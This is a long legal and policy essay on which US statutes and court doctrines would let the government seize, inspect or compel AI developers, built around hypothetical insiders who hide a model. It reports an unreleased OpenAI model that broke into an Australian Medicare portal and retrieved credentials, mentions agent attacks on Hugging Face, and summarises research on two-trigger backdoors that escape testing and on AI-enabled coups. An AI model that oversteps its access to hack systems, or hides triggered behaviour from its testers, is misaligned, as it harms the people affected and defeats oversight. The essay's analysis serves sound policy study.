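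The parallel power in Title 10 is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* lets the president use it only "in time of war or when war is imminent", but does not specify who decides imminence. The president can seize a "plant" equipped to make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" if its owner refuses an order. Congress has moved this provision from section 2538 to section 4882, and PolicyRisk's *Industrial Mobilization*, a private copy updated in September 2026, still includes it. A related statute, 50 U.S.C. 82, applies only in wartime and covers ships, aircraft and naval supplies. Its definition of a factory includes a building used for "any process", which describes a data center better than "plant" does.

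None of these statutes lets the government compel the people who know how to run the model to work for it. Section 3816 keeps state and federal employment standards in force at a seized plant, and employees can resign. The Selective Service Act's power to draft people expired in 1973. Truman could keep the mills running because the managers and workers stayed. If a developer's engineers left, officials might have a working data center but not know how to restart the model after a failure.

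### Communications, patents and copyrights

The U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, 47 U.S.C. 606, lets the president close communications facilities or put them under government control. To do this to radio stations, the president need only proclaim a national emergency. For wire facilities, which include cables and related equipment, the president must proclaim a war or threat of war involving the United States, and the power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does. An owner who rejects the government's offer of compensation gets 75% of it and can sue for more.

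The government could use this power to cut a data center's connection to the outside world. That would stop a public chatbot, because its users reach it over a network, but not a model running on disconnected machines. Officials might claim that the whole data center is a facility for wire communication because users' prompts and the model's answers travel by cable. But most of the work inside is computation, and the same reasoning would make almost any office with an internet connection a communications facility.

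Section 1498 of Title 28 differs in that it concerns permission to use an invention rather than possession of it. If the government or its contractor uses a patented invention without a license, the owner cannot get an injunction and can only sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The Engelberg Center, a research center at New York University, describes this as authority to use any patented invention without the owner's consent. Congress extended the rule to contractors in 1918, and KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that the change was meant to free contractors entirely from liability for infringement. Similar rules cover copyrights and chip designs.

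Under section 1498, the NSA can use a company's patented training method and pay later. But the section gives officials no right to enter a building and copy the weights, and it doesn't mention trade secrets. The weights may not be copyrightable, since copyright requires a human author and a training algorithm sets their values.

### Paying for a secret

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the main case on what the government owes when it takes a trade secret. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides, and it objected to the agency's plans to use the data in judging competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public. The Supreme Court held that the data was property because state law protected it as a trade secret. A trade secret is valuable because its owner can exclude others from it, and the owner loses that ability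 once the secret is disclosed.

But whether Monsanto had a claim depended on when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the pesticide law guaranteed confidentiality, so the agency's use or disclosure of data submitted in those years could be a taking if it breached that guarantee. From 1978 the law specified how the agency could use submitted data, and Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted knowing those terms.

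An AI company's claim for compensation therefore depends heavily on the terms of the government's early-access program. If testers promise in writing that they will only evaluate a developer's model, and an intelligence agency then uses it for hacking, the developer has a good claim. The claim would be weak if the developer had agreed to let the government use the model for any purpose.

Congress might try to exploit this by requiring every developer to hand over its weights before selling a model. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) makes that harder. A federal program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, without guaranteed payment. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must for land. It also rejected the argument that growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins, because selling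 an ordinary product is not a special privilege that the government can trade for property. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances, so the government would argue that a model is hazardous like a pesticide, while a developer would argue that it is an ordinary product like raisins. The government has the better argument if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, though *Monsanto* concerned safety data rather than the product itself.

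*Horne* plainly covers a seized drive, but it less clearly covers a copy of the weights, because the developer keeps the original. *Monsanto* is more useful to the developer in that case. If a secret's value lies in excluding others, a copy in government hands already takes some of that value, and a leak could destroy the rest. The risk of a leak grows with each official or contractor who has access.

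### What is an unreleased model worth?

Courts normally base compensation on what a willing buyer would have paid, and on what the owner lost rather than what the government gained. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the Supreme Court excluded from compensation for a tugboat requisitioned in wartime the part of its price that the government's own urgent demand had created. A developer therefore probably couldn't collect extra for the military's urgent need for its model.

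An unreleased model has no sales record, and its training cost is easier to measure than its value but a poor guide to it. jhallard, a former technical worker at a leading AI company, says in the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that much of a lab's success depends on luck, so a cheap training run may produce a better model than an expensive one. A court would probably have to rely on profit forecasts, which the company would have an incentive to make optimistic.

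Suppose a new model would earn its developer $200 million a month more than its old one at launch, and that this advantage would shrink steadily to nothing over ten months as competitors caught up, for a total of $1 billion. If officials copy the weights just before launch and guard them well, the developer still earns the $1 billion and loses only the license fee it could have charged for the copy. If the copy reaches competitors two months after launch, the developer could lose the remaining $640 million.

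A court usually values property as of the day the government took it, when nobody would know whether the copy was going to leak. If thieves later stole the copy from a federal server, the government could argue that the thieves caused the loss and that it had taken only a license. The developer would want the original price to include the risk of a leak, but nobody can reliably estimate that risk.

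During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the company had no other plant from which to serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the government owed not only rent for the building and machines but also compensation for any loss in the value of the company's customer relationships during the takeover. Sections 3816 and 4882 both provide for paying rent for a seized plant. If the government seized an AI developer's only data center for six months, its customers would move to competitors, and under *Kimball Laundry* the developer could claim compensation for that loss as well.

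The right to compensation can also work against an owner who wants the property back. In *Monsanto* the Court said that an owner generally can't get an injunction against a taking that a statute authorizes, as long as it can sue for payment afterwards. The steel companies got their injunction because no statute authorized the seizure. In their case the Court also doubted that they could have recovered compensation for an unlawful taking, and thought the damage to a going business would be hard to measure. A developer facing seizure would therefore first challenge the president's statutory authority. If that failed, it could only dispute the amount of compensation.

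### Should the government own the leading developers?

The law makes an outright seizure difficult, but Congress could change it. Supporters of a larger state role have disagreed since 2024 about what should replace private control.

Some arguments for a larger government role in AI start from national security. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted to control superintelligence or keep it from Chinese spies. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program. It mainly proposed long-term contracts and funding for private companies, along with top priority for AI supplies under the Defense Production Act, rather than a government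 laboratory.

Others want public control for economic or democratic reasons. A September 2024 report by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, summarized in Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024), argued that the government should build its own AI, from chips to applications, and regulate private AI companies like public utilities. This would add a public competitor without seizing any company. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would nationalize the two companies if investors lost faith in them. They argue that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. Their condition also matters legally, because the government could buy a failing company cheaply and with its owners' consent.

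Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed collecting equity in AI companies through a stock tax. Neither these shares nor the government stakes that Trump has discussed would by themselves let officials control how a company trains or releases its models. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, had been warning other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized." Karp was describing a political danger to the industry, not recommending nationalization.

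The Cairo Review essay predicts a more gradual process, which it calls soft nationalization. The government would first demand more information through reporting and testing. It would then attach conditions to training runs and releases, and later bring the companies into classified work and claim priority on their computing power. The companies would remain privately owned, much like defense contractors. The government would seriously consider an outright takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred.

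The early-access agreements and the Fable 5 letter of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Gradual control avoids most of the legal problems of seizure, because a company that agrees to a contract condition usually has no takings claim. But The Cairo Review also warns that officials are improvising the rules during crises. Foreign customers who can't predict when Washington will cut off an American model may turn to Chinese models that they can download and run themselves.

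One of the essay's triggers for tougher control is a loss of visibility, such as officials learning about a major training run too late. Discovering a hidden model would be an obvious example. Nationalization might not prevent a repeat, because a researcher at a state laboratory could also hide a result from the people in charge.

Some objections to nationalization are economic, and others concern staffing. David Sacks called Sanders's proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Lockwood objects that the government cannot solve its shortage of skilled people just by spending more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that China would see an American crash program to build superintelligence as a threat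 and might respond with sabotage.

jhallard takes up the problem of people in more detail, through an invented conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government first wins access to an existing model, but within three months better ones are available. It then forces the company to retrain a newer model, and three or four important researchers resign. Many leading researchers are already rich, and California's rules let them move straight to a competitor. Investors become nervous, the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, and classified work divides the staff. The government ends up controlling a company that no longer makes the best models.

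The scenario is plausible, but each step depends on the one before it, and jhallard assumes that competitors remain free to hire the people who leave. If the government took control of every leading developer at once, those people would have fewer places to go, at least inside the United States. jhallard also accepts that some military uses don't need the newest model. If officials wanted a single model to find flaws in critical software, even a few months of use might be worth the damage to the company. The argument is much stronger against a permanent takeover, because the government would then need the researchers to keep producing better models.

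## A test case: an insider who hides a model

Most of the powers a president might use against an AI developer apply only after an outside event, such as a foreign investment, a patent application or a refused defense order. An insider who wants to keep a model secret can avoid most of these events. Three hypothetical cases show which powers would remain.

In each case the developer is an American company with only American owners, everyone involved is a US citizen, and all the computers are in the United States. The company has no government contracts and has not applied for any patents. The hidden model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks.

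- The researcher has secretly fine-tuned a copy of the company's best model so that it no longer refuses to help with hacking. She keeps it on company machines under a dull file name, and none of her colleagues knows about it.
- The chief executive and five trusted colleagues have a finished model far ahead of anything the company has announced. They told the board that the training run failed, and they have told the government nothing.
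- The thief is an employee who has copied the weights of an unreleased model to servers that he rents privately. The company has not noticed.

| Power | Trigger | Who can receive the order | What it can require | Who reviews it | Does it reach the three cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the DPA | An inquiry that serves the act's purposes | Any person | Records, answers, inspection | District court, if someone refuses | All three, once officials know whom to ask |
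| Title I of the DPA | A national-defense finding | Anyone able to do the work | Service under a government contract | District court | Chief executive: arguably. Researcher and thief: hardly |
| Is-informed letter | A possible export of a controlled item | The exporter | No export without a license | Federal courts, with no ruling yet on an AI model | None |
| IEEPA freeze | A declared foreign emergency and a foreign interest in the property | Anyone under US jurisdiction | An end to all dealings, including use | Federal courts, perhaps in advance | None |
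| Section 721 | A foreign investment | The parties to the deal | Conditions, or sale of the stake | D.C. Circuit, but not the president's findings | None |
| Secrecy order | A patent application | The applicant and anyone who knows of the invention | Silence | Secretary of Commerce, on appeal | None |
| Plant seizure, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | Failure to fill a defense order | The company that failed | Possession of the facility | Federal courts | Chief executive: only after a refused order, and perhaps not the weights |
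| Control of wire communications, 47 U.S.C. 606 | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Owners of cables and related equipment | Closed or government-run connections | Federal courts | It could disconnect any of the models but not stop one |
| Search warrant | Probable cause of a crime | Whoever holds the place or the data | Search, and seizure of evidence | A judge, in advance | Thief: yes. Researcher: perhaps. Chief executive: only if he has committed some other crime |

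Officials could not use the freeze, the investment review, the secrecy order or the export letter, because nothing in this case triggers them. They would have to rely mainly on section 705, which Congress has extended only through December 11, and on the search warrant, which any federal prosecutor can request without involving the president.

### Finding out that the model exists

An order aimed at one model is possible only if someone suspects that the model exists. A general reporting duty, like the one in Biden's 2023 order, doesn't require that suspicion, but it depends on what the person filing the report knows and is willing to disclose. The chief executive would be reporting on a model he was hiding himself. The researcher's company would report honestly but omit her model because it didn't know about it, and the thief's company would list only the copies it knew about.

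Asking the chief executive whether the company has an unreported model can still help. Federal law doesn't generally require anyone to announce a new model, although some state disclosure laws come closer to doing so. But knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. If the chief executive denied having such a model and an employee later contradicted him, prosecutors might gain grounds for a search.

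An accident in Australia shows how slowly information can reach a government even when nobody is known to be hiding a model. In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model, running without the full safeguards of the company's public products, was researching government spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and found a way to run commands on the server.

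Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates, based on documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The breach happened early on June 19 in Australia, still June 18 in California. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed a government inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on September 19.

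The email arrived 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach either, although it had the logs. It found the breach only because a July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It then took 29 days to tell the Australian government.

The first report was also incomplete. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement, quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

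Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He described its disclosures as voluntary, and The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reported that OpenAI would support a mandatory system. The week before, the company had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

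That faster notice suggests OpenAI could have avoided most of the 29-day delay. The 54 days before the delay are more worrying for the researcher's case, because the evidence was in the company's own logs and nobody had a reason to look for it. Someone deliberately hiding a model would presumably stay undetected for longer. The company's logs would show only the original transfer, if the company had recorded it, and not the thief's use of his copy.

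### Who might notice

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, considered how the federal government might learn about a dangerous model in time to act. They suggested regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. Officials could also test models, read company reports, hear from whistleblowers, and watch public sources for signs such as a sudden purchase of AI hardware. To catch a theft, officials would rely more on traditional intelligence, such as intercepted messages showing that a foreign government knew about the model and wanted it.

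Interviews would work best against the chief executive. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, so an engineer outside his circle might have noticed that the "failed" run kept going for two months. Officials could also use section 705 to question the cloud company that rents computers to the developer. That company would know how much computing power the developer had used, though not necessarily for what, and would have less reason to lie.

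Interviews would probably do little to expose the researcher, who has told nobody about her model. Government tests wouldn't find it either, because testers see only the models that a company gives them. Wasil and colleagues also recommended stationing inspectors at AI developers, as the government does at nuclear plants. An inspector who could read the logs might notice her fine-tuning run, but the run could take less than a day and look like ordinary work.

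The thief needs hardware to run the model he took. If it has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights fill two terabytes, and he needs at least 25 Nvidia H100 chips just to hold them in memory. If he compresses each parameter to half a byte, seven chips are enough. Many ordinary businesses rent that many, so he would not stand out by renting them.

Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which some employees know that their company's new system could threaten national security but don't know whom in government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. The researchers recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI. This would be a cheap fix, and it would help most against the chief executive, because his is the only one of the three secrets that several people know.

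There is little data on how often insiders succeed in hiding things. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about AI, notes that organizations tend to underestimate insider activity because capable insiders work covertly. AI could make this worse by helping insiders avoid detection. If a company has never caught anyone hiding a model, its staff may be honest or its monitoring may be poor.

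*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends strict access controls, tamper-proof logs, and programs to detect insider threats. These measures would greatly hinder the researcher and the thief, who both have to copy something. They are less useful against a chief executive who can choose who reads the logs.

### Research on AI-enabled coups

Some researchers fear that a chief executive in this position could do much more than gain a commercial advantage. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that senior people in an AI project or a government could get exclusive access to systems with superhuman skill at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use these to build up power until they were able to stage a coup. Their summary, published by Forethought, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as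 the people most likely to try. That list includes the president, who would otherwise use emergency powers against the chief executive.

The report by Davidson and colleagues covers two kinds of concentration. A single AI project can get far ahead of the others, or a few people inside a project can have access that their colleagues lack. The hypothetical chief executive has both advantages.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use AI internally, describes a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom might warn someone or refuse to take part. If AI systems could do most of the work, the plotters would need fewer people, and officials would have fewer potential informants. Davidson and colleagues add that leaders could make AI workers loyal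 to them personally.

Both arguments rest on scenarios, and neither describes a real executive who tried this. A leading developer probably still needs far more than six people to train and run its best model, so officials have a reasonable chance of hearing about a hidden one. That chance would shrink as AI systems took over more of the work.

To prevent such coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, more government oversight of frontier projects, and sharing the strongest systems with several stakeholders. Auditors can check only the models they know about. Sharing would do more to prevent concealment, because several institutions would know about the model, but it would also give more people a chance to steal the weights.

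### Why a company must answer and a person may not have to

Once officials have a name, they must decide whether to send a demand to the company or to the individual. Companies have much weaker grounds for refusing than individuals do.

In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), salt producers refused to give the Federal Trade Commission extra reports on how they were complying with an order against unfair competition. They called the demand a "fishing expedition". The U.S. Supreme Court assumed that it was and upheld it anyway. An agency can investigate because it suspects a violation or to satisfy itself that there isn't one. The Court said companies have no "unqualified right to conduct their affairs in secret".

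The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably definite, and seek relevant information. Courts apply the same test to other agencies' subpoenas. Officials would therefore not need evidence against the chief executive to ask his company for a list of its trained models and the people who can use each one. They could ask every other large developer too, as long as the questions served the DPA's purposes. A company that thought the demand too broad would normally have to ask the agency to narrow it before asking a court to find it excessive.

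One of the salt companies worried that if the Commission won, it could make car manufacturers file cars with their reports. The Court replied that the Commission's power stopped well short of that. Although a model is easier to file than a car, a developer could make the same objection to an order to include its model with a report.

An executive also can't withhold company records because they would incriminate him. The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell ran two small companies, with his wife and mother as the other directors. A grand jury subpoenaed the companies' records, and he argued that handing them over would make him a witness against himself. The Court ruled against him 5–4 because the records belonged to the companies and he held them only as their agent. Prosecutors could use the records against him but could not tell a jury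 that he had produced them.

The chief executive would therefore have to produce the training logs even if they showed that he had deceived investors. He could still refuse to answer questions about them if his answers might incriminate him. Officials would do better to send the demand to the board or the company's chief lawyer, which would also alert the recipient to what he was hiding.

A person who holds private records has more protection. The Fifth Amendment doesn't cover the contents of business papers that someone wrote voluntarily, but it can cover the act of handing them over. In *United States v. Doe* (1984), the owner of an unincorporated business could refuse a subpoena because producing his records would have amounted to admitting that they existed, were genuine and were in his possession. This protection can disappear if the government already knows those things. In *Fisher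 v. United States* (1976), the Court held that it didn't apply to tax papers whose existence and location were "a foregone conclusion".

If the thief handed over the weights, he would admit that he had them, which is most of the case against him. The government could argue that the weights are company records, so Braswell's rule applies. In *Bellis v. United States* (1974), a lawyer had to produce his firm's financial records even though the firm had dissolved. The thief could reply that he took the copy for himself and never held it as the company's agent. Appeals courts disagree about whether former employees can claim Fifth Amendment protection to withhold company records, and the federal appeals court in New York has let them do so since 1999. He would have a better chance there if he had already quit, unless the company's logs recorded the transfer and made his possession a foregone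 conclusion.

The Fifth Amendment privilege therefore protects the thief more than it protects a chief executive who has hidden a model without breaking any law. An honest answer could not incriminate the executive, so he could not invoke the privilege, and a court could jail him for contempt if he refused to testify.

In the researcher's case, officials might not need to compel anyone. The company owns the machines, so it can search them and voluntarily give the government what it finds. It would probably want to, since her model could also be used to attack the company. Officials might solve the problem faster by calling the company's security team than by using any of the powers in the table.

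### An ordinary search warrant

With a search warrant, agents take the evidence themselves, so the suspect doesn't have to produce anything. To get one, a prosecutor has to give a judge a sworn statement showing probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place. A warrant does not require a national emergency, a foreign interest or a link to national defense. Agents usually arrive without notice, and they can seize or copy storage drives and search them later.

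An insider who steals a model is easy to prosecute. Stealing a trade secret is a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. He had uploaded files to a personal cloud account over roughly a year. His case shows that ordinary criminal law works against this kind of insider, but also that a large technology company can miss the copying for a long time.

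The trade-secret statute requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner, so a thief who wanted political power or to expose the company could argue that he lacked that intent. The argument would matter more at trial than at the warrant stage, because a judge needs only probable cause to issue a warrant.

It is less clear that the researcher has committed a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate the federal computer-fraud law, which covers people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them. A researcher who has permission to open the weights would have the same defense, even if company policy forbade what she did with them. Prosecutors would need to charge another offense, such as trade-secret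 theft or a plan to use the model for hacking.

A warrant against the chief executive depends on whether he has done more than keep a secret. Lying to the board may violate his duties to the company, but that is mostly a matter for civil courts. If he raised money from investors while telling them that the training run had failed, prosecutors might have a fraud case and could search for evidence.

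The company can also go to court itself. Since 2016, victims of trade-secret theft have been able to ask a federal judge, in extraordinary circumstances, to have officers seize the stolen material without warning the person who has it. The court then holds what they seize. This could help the company, but only if it discovers the theft first.

A warrant lets the government use the model only as evidence. Agents could examine it to prove the case, but if the NSA started using it for its own operations, the owner could claim compensation for a taking.

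### Copies, passwords and missing skills

Even with a valid order, officials may be unable to get control of the model. The thief can copy its two terabytes in less than 27 minutes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. A subpoena gives him days or weeks to respond, which is enough time to make another copy. A surprise search is therefore much safer than a written demand when officials suspect an individual.

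Officials would still have trouble proving they had found every copy. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government has few options once weights have spread, because it can't "unrelease" them. In one of their scenarios, a foreign power steals a model, probably with an insider's help. If an insider has already sent the weights abroad, arresting him will not get them back.

The insider might also delete everything. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but someone who already faces a long sentence may take the risk. Officials who only wanted to stop the model might not mind, but deletion could severely hinder any effort to learn what it had done or which computer networks it had already broken into.

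Encryption causes similar problems. A company has to produce records in a usable form, so the researcher's employer would have to unlock any files it had the keys to. If only she had the password, officials would again have to argue about the Fifth Amendment. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Atlanta let a man refuse to decrypt his hard drives, partly because prosecutors could not show that they knew what was on them. New Jersey's highest court took the opposite view of phone passcodes in 2020, and the US Supreme Court does not appear to have settled the question.

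Officials who get the unlocked weights may still lack the capability. They also need software to run the model, and perhaps the instructions and tools its creator used to get good results. The DPA does not let the government conscript her to explain them. An experienced team could probably work out most of this for a standard model, but it might take weeks.

An insider can also hide an ability inside a model that everyone knows about. Banerjee and Aarne describe backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when a model receives a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. A careful attacker can require two triggers at once, so that the behavior is unlikely to appear in the company's tests. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger, but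 the number of documents needed did not grow with model size in those experiments.

Government testers could therefore have full access to the researcher's model and still find nothing unusual. Banerjee and Aarne suggest examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers, but they describe these methods as underdeveloped.

Speed matters in all three cases. In one scenario, Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt work on a dangerous system, secure its weights and bring experts together within 48 hours. None of the powers in the table clearly lets officials order a wholly American company to stop training a model that quickly. In practice, officials would need the company to cooperate. The researcher's and the thief's employers probably would. The chief executive might refuse, but his board could overrule or fire him.

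### Changing one fact at a time

Small changes to the facts can give the government a new power, though usually a narrow one.

If a Gulf fund bought a small stake, with a board observer seat, in the chief executive's company, CFIUS might be able to ask the company about unreleased models. The chief executive could answer falsely, but he would risk prosecution. The fund's stake wouldn't help officials much with the researcher or the thief, because the company doesn't know what either of them is hiding.

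If the researcher gave a copy of the weights to a colleague from Canada on a temporary work visa, the deemed export rule might apply, and Commerce could send the company an is-informed letter against further sharing with foreigners. The letter would not stop the researcher from running the model herself, but if she willfully ignored it, she would commit a crime, and agents could get a warrant.

The colleague's nationality would not be enough for a freeze under IEEPA, because someone who has only looked at a model doesn't own any part of it. If the researcher had promised the colleague a share of the profits, the president could argue that the colleague had an interest in the model. The president would still need a declared emergency.

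A government contract would help the government in different ways depending on its terms. If the chief executive's company sold the Defense Department an ordinary chatbot, the department would get no automatic right to a secret model. But it could pressure the company by threatening to stop buying from it or to designate it a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic. If federal money had paid to develop the hidden model, standard defense contract clauses would usually give the government broad rights to use it, and officials would have a much simpler case than under any emergency power.

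Finally, the chief executive's circle might apply for a patent on the method they used to train the model. A secrecy order would not stop them from using the method, but officials would learn from the application that it existed and who had invented it. Officials could then send the company a section 705 demand for a list of every model it had trained that way. The company might object that agencies may inspect patent applications only to decide whether to keep them secret.

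## The risk of executive overreach and the proposed limits

The statutes that would be hard to use against a hidden model work much better against publicly known companies, which makes them easy to misuse. A president who found a hidden capability could also misuse it.

### Findings that nobody has to prove

Most of these statutes let the president decide whether he has met their conditions. On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under Title III of the DPA, covering coal, large-scale energy infrastructure, the power grid, petroleum and natural gas. According to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*, each one waived the act's usual preconditions, which include notice to Congress, waiting periods and a finding on cost-effectiveness. The DPA allows such waivers only if the president determines that he must act to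 avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense.

A shortage of grid equipment is plausible, but a crippling shortage of petroleum and gas is less so, because the United States was already the world's largest producer of both fuels. Still, these findings did not force any company to do anything, because Title III only provides funding. Title I does allow the government to compel companies, and its "necessary or appropriate" test is looser than the Title III test that Trump said he had met five times in one day.

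### Orders the public can't read

When the president declares an emergency, he has to publish the declaration and name the powers he is using, but powers that need no emergency may leave no public record. After a private letter from Commerce took Fable 5 offline, Chris McGuire tried to explain the letter on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. McGuire is a former State Department and White House official who had worked on AI and chips, but he could say only that the letter "one way or another" regulated exporting the model or using it remotely. Anthropic's customers were even less able to work out whether the order was lawful.

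The government sometimes has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. That reason justifies withholding the technical evidence, but not the name of the statute.

Since the 1950s, officials have also maintained secret draft orders for a president to sign in a catastrophe. Records show that some early drafts provided for censorship and for detaining people thought to be dangerous. No president appears to have signed one, and any claim that a current draft deals with AI would be a guess.

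### Punishing a critic

The evidence for selective targeting is stronger than for any other kind of abuse. A federal judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, although in the related case the appeals court in Washington saw an ordinary procurement decision. Anthropic received the Fable 5 letter less than four months after the ban.

The administration had already done something similar outside AI. In 2025 Trump issued orders against law firms that had represented or employed his opponents, threatening their access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. Four firms sued, and four district judges struck the orders down. Nine others made deals with the White House and together promised nearly $1 billion of free legal work. A president can therefore get most of what he wants from an order that would lose in court if its targets would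 rather settle.

AI developers also have strong reasons to settle. They need government customers, export permission, and goodwill from the officials who review their next model. A lawsuit might block one order without protecting the company from later ones.

### A president who takes the capability for himself

There is no public evidence that a president has taken a private AI capability for personal or partisan use, so what follows is conjecture. The risk is worth taking seriously partly because AI could replace the people who might refuse to help with a coup, as Davidson and colleagues warn. A president could begin legally, by replacing staff with AI in the name of efficiency.

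Suppose a president learns that a chief executive is hiding a model that can break into computer networks. If the president demands the model under a statute, company lawyers will read the written order, and a judge might too. A private bargain would draw less attention. The chief executive could let a few officials loyal to the president use the model to read the opposition's email before an election, and in return the Justice Department would leave him alone.

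Nobody has issued an order in this story, so courts have nothing to set aside and Congress has no emergency to end. Breaking into the email accounts would be a crime, but the president can pardon the people who did it. He is also better protected himself since *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for their core constitutional powers, including their discussions with the Justice Department about investigations, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Spying on a rival's campaign ought to count as unofficial, but prosecutors would still have trouble proving it because the Court also limited their use of official acts as evidence.

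The plan could fail in ordinary ways. It needs people to run the model and sort through the email, and any of them might go to a reporter.

Davidson and colleagues propose more government oversight of AI projects as one remedy, but it could make this case worse. If the White House receives reports on every powerful model, a corrupt president can use them to learn which one to ask for. A president would find it much harder to keep a model to himself if congressional committees of both parties and an independent testing body also received the reports.

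### What a court can review

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 is the usual basis for suing a federal agency. It requires agencies to follow certain procedures and lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority. Congress has exempted several of the powers a president might use on an AI developer from some or all of the Act.

| Power | Do the act's ordinary procedures apply? | Can a court set the order aside as arbitrary? |
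|---|---|---|
| DPA, Titles I and VII | No, though the DPA has its own comment period for regulations | Probably, if an agency issued it |
| Export controls | Mostly no | No, the statute excludes this kind of review |
| IEEPA | Partly, with an exception for foreign affairs | Yes for an agency's order, no for the president's own |
| Foreign-investment review | No | Not the president's decision or findings |

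Export controls have the weakest protection against overreach. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that the official had no power to issue it. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the Supreme Court in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, compared the second argument to a "Hail Mary pass". It succeeds only when an order plainly violates the statute.

Courts also defer to presidents on national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries. The challengers pointed to Trump's statements about Muslims, but five justices decided that a plausible security purpose was enough. A year later, though, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that officials had contrived it.

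An AI developer facing an export order would much rather rely on the census ruling, but that ruling rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which doesn't apply to export controls. The developer would instead have to prove retaliation under the First Amendment, possibly without seeing classified evidence.

### Why ending an emergency takes two thirds

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs only a majority in each house and doesn't go to the president. The Supreme Court undid this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress switched to joint resolutions, which the president can veto.

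If every member of Congress votes, a president needs only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain a veto and keep an emergency in force. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the required two-thirds.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, has counted more than 130 statutory powers that an emergency declaration can make available. It has also counted more than 40 emergencies in force at once, the oldest of which, over Iran, dates from November 1979. A president can therefore look through many existing emergencies for one that roughly fits his purpose.

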